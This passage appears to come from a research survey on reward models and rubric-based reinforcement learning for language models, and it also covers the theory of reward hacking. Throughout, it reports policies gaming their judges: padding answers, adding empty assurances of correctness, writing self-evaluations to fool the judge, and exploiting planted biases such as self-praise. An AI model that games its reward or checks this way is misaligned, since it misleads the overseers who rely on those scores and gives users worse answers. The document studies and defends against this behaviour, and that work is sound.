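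Wu and colleagues compared Seedream-3.0 with a version about one fifth as large. With a judge of 26 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, the full model scored 3.2 points higher and the small one 1.8 points higher. They conclude that larger generators need correspondingly larger reward models to reach their full potential. However, they tested only two generators from one family and did not repeat the runs. Their results show that the larger generator benefited more, not that it needed a judge of any particular size.

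These results may not carry over to language models trained with GRPO. The image generators were trained using the reward model's gradient, which indicates how to change an image to raise its score. A larger judge may provide a better gradient as well as better scores, but GRPO would use only the scores.

### A small judge with a reference answer

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) got good results from a judge much smaller than the model it trained. Their reward model, PrefBERT, has 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5 for quality. They used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to give long answers to open-ended questions, and trained another copy of the policy with a general 3-billion-parameter reward model.

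Human raters gave the PrefBERT policy 3.36, the untrained policy 3.21 and the policy trained with the larger judge 2.55, whereas GPT-4 rated the two trained policies almost equally, at 3.98 for PrefBERT and 3.99 for the larger judge. The PrefBERT policy averaged at least 3.5 with human raters on each of the three datasets, so the published overall figure of 3.36 must contain an error. The larger judge had rewarded length, and by step 60 its policy was writing answers as long as the program allowed. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the PrefBERT policy.

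This shows that a judge with one twentieth of the policy's parameters can be useful, though it does not isolate the effect of size. PrefBERT beat the larger judge, but it was trained on different data and compared each answer with a reference answer that the larger judge was not given. Nobody tested a larger judge that had the reference answers. The human evidence is also modest because the raters were four of the researchers, although they did not know which model had written each answer.

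### Changing the policy or changing the judge

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, varied the policy and the judge separately on school-level mathematics problems. The judge saw a solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was the log-probability of the judge answering "yes" to "Is the answer correct?" With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model serving as its own judge improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained with the correct answers.

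Rentschler and Roberts then kept the judge fixed and trained five policies with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, whose final accuracies differed widely. When they kept the policy fixed and varied the judge, the accuracies differed less. They see this as consistent with the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one.

However, the policies probably differed in mathematical ability before training, so their final accuracies would differ even with a perfect judge. Most of the judges were also small models of similar size, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges far weaker than the policy.

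The choice of judge mattered more as training continued. With two of the judges, accuracy peaked and then declined. In a much longer run in which Qwen3 judged itself, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to add empty assurances, such as saying that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the rewards from four different judges did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented it, which again suggests that a little reliable information can help more than extra judges.

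### Why judging can be easier than writing

Checking a completed Sudoku is faster than solving one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference, called the generation-verification gap, to explain why training a reward model helps at all.

A developer with a set of human preferences can train the policy on them directly, as in the original, offline form of DPO, or train a reward model on them and use it to score new answers from the policy. The reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the data it learned from, and the new answers add none. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, both methods produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions.

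In practice, training through a reward model works better than training directly on the preference data. An experiment on summarising Reddit posts compared the two, using the same preference data, starting model and DPO loss for both. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post and was updated on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the online policies won more comparisons, and their lead stayed between 10 and 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data varied.

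Swamy and colleagues explain the lead by arguing that a good judge is easier to learn than a good policy. In a maze, for example, a judge only needs to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs to learn the right direction at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so limited data may be enough to train a good judge but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that the judge rates highly, which takes computation but no further human preferences.

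They also tested other explanations for the advantage. If the extra samples themselves made learning easier, more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set barely changed the win rate. The advantage also remained when all the preference data came from a single model, so it did not depend on training the reward model on a wider range of answers.

For summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well at best-of-N selection as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is easy enough for small models. But size could still matter in reinforcement learning, which depends on more than the order of the scores. Gao and colleagues tested reward models across a thousandfold range of sizes and found that larger ones clearly helped in best-of-N sampling as well.

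### Tasks where the gap closes

If this explanation is right, the advantage of a reward model should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, choosing the words is about as simple as judging them. The online method improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- **Matching a reference.** Here they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order. To predict this score, a judge has to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. The online method brought no improvement, although an extra round of offline training did, so there was still room to improve.

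Both results fit the theory, but other differences between these tasks and ordinary summarisation could also explain them. The results also help explain why PrefBERT succeeded, since knowing a good reference answer can be the hardest part of judging and PrefBERT received one as input. Written criteria may also help a weak judge by splitting a hard judgement into simpler checks, as the next section discusses.

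### What this predicts for a weak judge

The theory implies that a judge can write worse answers than the policy it trains and still rank the policy's answers well. This should work best when good answers take many steps to produce but are easy to recognise. It is less promising when recognising a good answer requires the same knowledge as writing one.

But the theory is about how easily a judge can learn, not how well it withstands a policy that exploits its mistakes. Suppose a weak judge accepts 70% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Correct solutions receive higher rewards on average, so training favours them despite the judge's errors. But if the judge accepts 90% of wrong solutions that end with a confident assurance, training will favour these over correct solutions once the policy produces a few of them. Rentschler and Roberts's long run followed this pattern even though the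 judge and the policy were the same model, so a judge as capable as its policy is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies strong models trained by weaker supervisors. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and the resulting model did better than GPT-2 across language benchmarks. They hypothesized that the labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this hypothesis mathematically for reward models.

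This suggests training a strong judge on a weak judge's labels instead of using the weak judge directly. The strong judge may learn the general pattern without copying every mistake, but it can also learn the mistakes if they are regular enough. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines how such judges perform on preferences unlike those in their training data, where an advantage on familiar data may not carry over.

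*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a weak model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then uses the resulting change in the weak model's probabilities as a reward for the strong model. This reward is much like the log-ratio reward in the second section.

For example, training might raise the share of solutions in which the weak model checks its work from 2% to 20%. If a strong model already checks its work half the time, copying the weak model would make it worse. Applying the same relative change in probabilities to the strong model, with a KL penalty weight of 1, would raise its share from 50% to about 92%. The method avoids the weak model's limits only if the change that helped the weak model also helps the strong one.

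A weak model can also give advice instead of a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques each of a strong model's answers, and the strong model learns to make the same predictions without the critique as it makes with it. The critic doesn't need to know the right answer, but its comments must be useful and not misleading.

A policy's training before reinforcement learning can matter as much as its supervisor. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Llama models from several starting points under three kinds of weak supervision. The instruction-tuned model did not improve under any of them. Models learned substantially only if they had first been fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, and fine-tuning on final answers alone was not enough. Extra pretraining strengthened the effect but could not replace the reasoning examples.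 A developer whose policy fails to learn from a weak judge may therefore need to change the policy's earlier training rather than the judge.

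## Do written criteria make a reward rich enough for open-ended tasks?

A rubric replaces the question "How good is this answer?" with a list of smaller yes-or-no questions, which are easier for a judge to answer. Policies can learn a lot from this kind of reward. In one experiment, training with rubrics more than tripled a model's score on a hard medical test. But a rubric always leaves something out, so a policy trained on one for long enough can keep scoring higher while its answers become bloated and less accurate.

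### From many criteria to one number

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at the company Scale AI, uses a typical formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

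$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose someone asks what to do about chest pain, and the rubric has four criteria. (The example is invented.)

| Criterion | Weight | Thorough answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to seek emergency care | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains what to do while waiting | 2 | Yes | No |
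| Recommends a dangerous dose of a drug | −5 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **10/15** | **10/15** |

The thorough answer earns 10 points for content and none for safety, while the short answer earns 5 for content and 5 for avoiding the error. Because both total 10, GRPO gives them the same advantage, and the update doesn't reflect that one needs a correction and the other needs more detail. Four yes-or-no verdicts have 16 possible combinations, but these weights give only ten different rewards.

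HealthBench subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides the result by only the positive points available. Under this formula, both answers score 5/10. For any one prompt, the two formulas rank answers identically and give the same GRPO advantages, unless the training program raises negative scores to zero. In that case, an answer that does nothing right scores zero whether or not it recommends the dangerous dose.

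The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics as a "structurally superior interface" between human values and training, because scalar rewards are an insufficient formalism. That overstates the difference, since the formula above also produces a scalar. What a rubric improves is the judgement behind the number. The judge knows what to look for, and partial credit gives a finer scale than pass or fail, so fewer answers tie. (Some methods turn the separate verdicts into guidance for individual tokens, which belongs with the later discussion of written feedback.)

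### Large gains on a medical test

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations, with about 11 criteria each. They tested it on the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Model | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
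| OpenAI o3 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with its original version as judge | 0.446 |
| GPT-5 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with its current version as judge | 0.486 to 0.500 |

In the last row, the policy graded its own answers throughout training, so the judge changed as the policy did. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts rose and fell with the length of its answers but did not deteriorate overall. Self-grading also cut the time per training step by up to 30%, because the judge needed no separate processors.

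Qwen3-32B is a lenient grader. It gave the answers it wrote before training an average score of 0.288, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147. The training still worked, probably because raising every answer's score by the same amount leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

The gains were largest for completeness and responding to the context of a conversation. Communication got worse because the answers grew until they reached the length limit and became less clear and concise. The test criteria came from the same benchmark as the training data. The policy clearly learned to meet new criteria of a familiar kind, but the test didn't measure whether a patient or doctor would prefer its answers.

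Results on other tasks have been less impressive. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025), an early and influential version of the method, gives each prompt its own fixed rubric. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) reran this version with Qwen3-4B as the policy and a 27-billion-parameter judge. The policy's score rose from 54.9 to 56.5 on a writing benchmark but fell from 60.9 to 60.0 on a role-play benchmark, where two of the four qualities measured improved and two got worse. A general rubric shared by all prompts did almost as well, at 56.3 on writing and 59.9 on role-play.

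AI companies have used written criteria for several years. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt. According to Ye and colleagues, Moonshot AI had a judge compare pairs of answers against a limited set of criteria for Kimi K2 (2025). Ye and colleagues instead used many criteria specific to each prompt, partly to make the reward harder to exploit. When training models to follow complex instructions, He and colleagues saw the models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, so they added criteria to penalise this.

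### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two reasons a rubric score can rise even when the answers do not improve. The judge may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, which they call verifier failure, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong judge (gpt-oss-120b). On answers from the model before GRPO training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both domains.

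Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and asked the panel to grade them. The table gives the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The medical policy trained with the weak judge got slightly worse late in training. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy was still useful, but with the strong judge the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The growing share of false credit doesn't by itself prove that answers got worse, because the policy may have run out of real improvements. False credit also grew under the weak judge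 for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to small policies.

The judges made three kinds of errors about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited statements that the answer merely implied, and accepted a related idea in place of the one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Longer training produced more of these errors without changing their proportions.

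Some of the strong judge's "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. In medicine, it scored 80.2 on a 100-point measure of agreement, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, and the weak judge scored 76.3. The difference between the weak and strong judges is therefore more trustworthy than the strong judge's exact rate of false credit.

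### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate judge did not solve the other problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric in hand, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

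| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Presence criteria, which are met by including something such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which are met by leaving out something such as a false statement, carried only 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but they can't realistically list every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became almost three times as long.

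The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions to the judges. They had no rubric for the particular question, but general instructions told them to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Longer answers tend to contain more false claims even when each claim is just as reliable. The results roughly fit this pattern, since as answers to a given prompt met more of the "presence" criteria, the number of false claims rose but the proportion did not. A reader who wants thoroughness might therefore be less critical than these judges, although five false medical claims are still worse than two.

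On HealthBench prompts, the same policy declined much less. Its overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and judges without rubrics preferred the original model on 57% of prompts that had a clear winner. This may be because the prompts drew out less padding, as answers to them grew by only 70%. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller decline with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to "absence" criteria. That explanation is less likely, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and these judges never saw them.

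Quality fell less with the strong judge. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall medical quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, while science quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may account for part of these differences.

### Which biases a policy finds

Both problems begin with some feature that raises the score without improving the answer. To study how policies find such features, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL. It adds a known bias to the score of an ordinary rubric judge:

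$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has a favoured feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. Because the experimenters know the clean score, they can see when the policy starts optimizing for the bonus instead.

They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, with four judge biases for each. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, perhaps because it produced the favoured feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. Training with the clean judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a judge that favoured self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

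The policy found a bias sooner if the feature it favored was compatible with good work. In the runs where exploitation began within about 120 steps, good answers had the feature roughly as often as poor ones early in training. In the two slowest runs, the odds of a good answer having the feature were only about half those of a poor answer. In that case, ordinary training discourages the feature, which delays its discovery.

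Once the policy had found a bias, how quickly it exploited the bias depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. In five runs, the share of answers with the feature grew by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was a strict layout, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly. It produced the other features at least 95% of the time when asked.

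Six runs with one small model can only suggest a pattern, but the pattern fits the medical experiment well. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, and a model can easily write them, so a rubric that accidentally rewards length is especially easy to exploit.

### Knowing when to stop

To decide when to stop training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would have been to write them without the rubric:

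$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x) - \log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x,\text{rubric})\big]\;\text{per token}$$

As the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ and the panel's score both peaked in the middle of training, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it.

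In the same measurements, the model gained more from reading the medical rubric than from training on its score. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel, compared with 0.25 without it. During training with the weak judge, the model's score without the rubric never rose above 0.38. Much of the difference comes from facts the rubric supplies, since about half of its weight goes to specific statements the answer should make. Even so, the model learned very little of the rubric's content from the score.

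Another option is to monitor the training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers and looks for patterns that have become more common. Its best version dated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average across the six runs, without access to the clean scores. Each run had a single artificial bias, which is probably easier to spot than the mix of biases in a real judge.

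### Looking for the likeliest flaw

Checking every criterion is expensive, and some tasks have more criteria than anyone could list. A program, for instance, should work for every possible input. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from the observation that an answer meets all its criteria exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. They train a second model, the critic, to find that criterion:

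$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

The critic reads answer $y$ and proposes a criterion $c$, such as "the birth year is correct". An outside validator checks whether $y$ meets $c$ and returns 1 if it does or 0 if it doesn't. The policy is rewarded when the answer passes, and the critic is rewarded when it fails.

For biographies, the validator compared claims with Wikipedia. The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, where precision is the share of claims that are correct:

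| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| General reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Check the likeliest flaw | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic's policy was slightly more precise than one trained by checking every fact, and it needed 5.7 times fewer checks. The test covered only 50 people, so the small lead in precision matters less than the reduction in checks. In programming, the method averaged 53.2 on a set of benchmarks, against 52.3 for training on full test suites, with about 2% as many test runs.

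The policy here learned from a single yes-or-no verdict, which carries less information than a weighted rubric score. The verdict was useful because it concerned the right question and came from a reliable source. With random verdicts in place of the validator's, precision for the smaller Qwen3-4B fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. With the critic frozen, precision was slightly higher than with a learning critic (0.825 against 0.817), but the policy achieved this by saying less, stating 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6.

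Because the critic generates criteria as it goes, it can catch flaws that a fixed rubric omits. But it needs a validator that can confirm whether a flaw is real, so it works much better for factual errors and software bugs than for tedious prose.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores are comparable.

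Randomly ignoring criteria leaves the ranking of answers much the same on average, but it adds noise, especially for answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth a point each. If every criterion has an even chance of being ignored, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second only 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

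They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold evaluator, on benchmarks that were not part of the training data:

| Criteria ignored | HealthBench Hard, peak | HealthBench Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

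Runs with and without dropout peak at nearly the same score, so dropout helps by slowing the decline afterward. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the ordinary run lost 21.5 points after its peak, while the run with 50% dropout lost 16.4. A developer who could stop the ordinary run at its peak would do better than one who let the dropout run continue. Dropout adds almost no overhead and is most useful to developers who cannot tell where the peak is.

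Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes them 50% of the time. Group dropping further improved the gold score and reduced false credit at every model size tested.

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving extra weight to the criteria on which the sampled answers differ most, which provide the most reward variance. The late HealthBench score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and false credit was the highest of any medical run at that model size. A possible reason is that answers differ most on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. This is another case in which a stronger signal did not improve training, although it comes from a single run.

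Dropout cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric. The gold evaluator also used rubrics, so these experiments provide little evidence about padding and other faults that rubrics tend to miss.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Developers can also look for the gaps in advance. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but has a serious flaw. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model confirms that the flaw matters, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The cycle runs up to seven times.

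The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. They were only slightly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers.

The researchers then trained three small policies with rubrics from each of five methods and scored them on five measures. The repaired rubrics came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, though often narrowly. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, they raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the runner-up's rubrics. They raised Qwen3-4B's score from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the runner-up's. Both losses were on measures that don't correct for length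 or style, which suggests that the repaired rubrics encourage less padding. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the experiment did not track a gold score during training. An attacker can also find only the flaws that it and the confirming model recognise, and the policy may find others.

### Changing the reward during training

Li and colleagues revise the reward throughout the policy's training. Every five steps, a designer model examines recent answers and their scores, identifies a weakness and proposes several changes. It can rewrite the criteria, change how the judge scores them or change how the scores combine, for example by turning a small deduction into a heavy penalty. The system tests each proposal on the same answers and adopts one only if it fixes the problem without disturbing scores that were already sound.

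The scores below are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three outside judges:

| Reward | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Evolving reward system | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Evolving criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final reward system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

The evolving system's advantage in writing is slight, since fixed rubrics for each prompt reached 56.5. Its advantage in role-play is substantial, because every other method left the policy worse than before training, including two that update their criteria during training. One of those two had more than twice the evolving system's reward variance (0.0137 against 0.0063) but scored only 59.6. Only the evolving system made known reward-hacking patterns rarer than in the model's answers before training.

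In the last and most informative row of the table, using the final reward system from the start eliminated the whole gain in role-play. This suggests that the final system is not simply better than the earlier ones, which agrees with the theoretical result of Razin and colleagues that the best reward depends on the current policy. A policy learns nothing from a penalty for a habit it has not yet developed, or from a distinction between excellent answers if it cannot write them.

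If the criteria change during training, something fixed has to constrain them, or they could drift towards whatever the policy already does well. In *EvoRubric* (2026), the policy writes new criteria, a frozen copy of the original policy rejects invalid ones, and a separate frozen judge does the scoring. This method beat the strongest comparable one by 3.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter policy and by 2.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three training runs and five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science.

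## How closely must a reward match the true goal before strong optimisation is safe?

Optimising a policy against a rubric that leaves something out can improve the policy for a while and then make it worse. Several theorems about rewards in general show that, under unlimited optimisation, almost any mismatch between the reward and the true goal can cause harm. But real training is limited, and the most negative results rely on assumptions that fit a pretrained judge poorly.

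### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Suppose an answer has two attributes, completeness $a$ and clarity $b$, and neither can fall below zero. True quality is $a + b$, limited space requires $a^2 + b^2 \leq 100$, and the reward counts only completeness. (The example is invented, but the constraint has the same form as one in the paper.)

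| Completeness (the reward) | Clarity | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At the start, an extra unit of completeness lowers clarity by about 0.2 units, but by the fourth row it lowers clarity by about two. True quality therefore rises and then falls, like the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured.

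Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The final state isn't always worse than the starting point. An answer that began with 2 for both attributes would improve from 4 to 10, because it had so much unused room. But the loss can be arbitrarily large if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition often holds because of diminishing returns.

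Judges rarely ignore an attribute completely. If the reward in the example gave clarity half its proper weight, quality under full optimisation would end at 13.42, 95% of the best possible. With a fifth of the proper weight, quality would end at 11.77, roughly where it started. Undervaluing an attribute can therefore do much less harm than omitting it. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied came closer to omission, and their policy became more complete but far less concise.

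*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that use tools. It argues that the number of ways to do a task badly grows with the number of tool combinations, while the number of checks developers write grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools, so the share of quality that the checks cover falls towards zero. The paper assumes both growth rates. A judge that reads the whole transcript might notice a harmful combination of tools even if nobody wrote a check for it.

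### Rewards that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for a proxy reward that is safe however the policy changes. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

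Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each cleaned room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

A proxy reward that counts only attic cleaning becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and is worth 1.9 to the owner. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a higher proxy reward of 1 but is worth only 1 to the owner.

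Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains this geometrically. Unless the gradients of the two rewards point in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Language models are stochastic policies, so the result applies to them. For a single prompt, a useful and unhackable proxy would have to be the true reward, rescaled and shifted.

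Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a proxy score of 0.6 and a true quality of 0.5. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both measures. The first policy gets the higher proxy score, although the second has the higher true quality. Fully maximising the proxy would still produce the best answer.

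A hackable proxy is therefore not necessarily harmful. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unhackability is arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". The definition is easier to satisfy when there are only finitely many policies to consider, but not when the policies are merely restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones. If a developer is choosing between ten saved versions of a model, for example, an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists except in degenerate cases, though the reward they actually have may still be hackable.

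A proxy reward can delay training even if it gives the best answer the highest score. Shang and colleagues note that undeserved partial credit for a bad answer can delay training just as partial credit for a mediocre one does.

### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show when a KL penalty fails to limit the damage from an imperfect reward. They model the proxy reward as true quality plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors make the starting model's rewards heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model, while true quality hardly changes.

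To build such a policy, take the starting model and raise the probability of scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. Those answers each score at least $t$, so the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The cost is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

where $P(U>t)$ is the starting model's probability of scoring above $t$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. For example, suppose that probability is $1/t^3$, and let $c = 10$:

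| Threshold | New share of answers above it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

In the second row, the policy behaves like the starting model in all but one of every 100,000 answers. If the starting model's rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 would allow a gain of at most 0.024.

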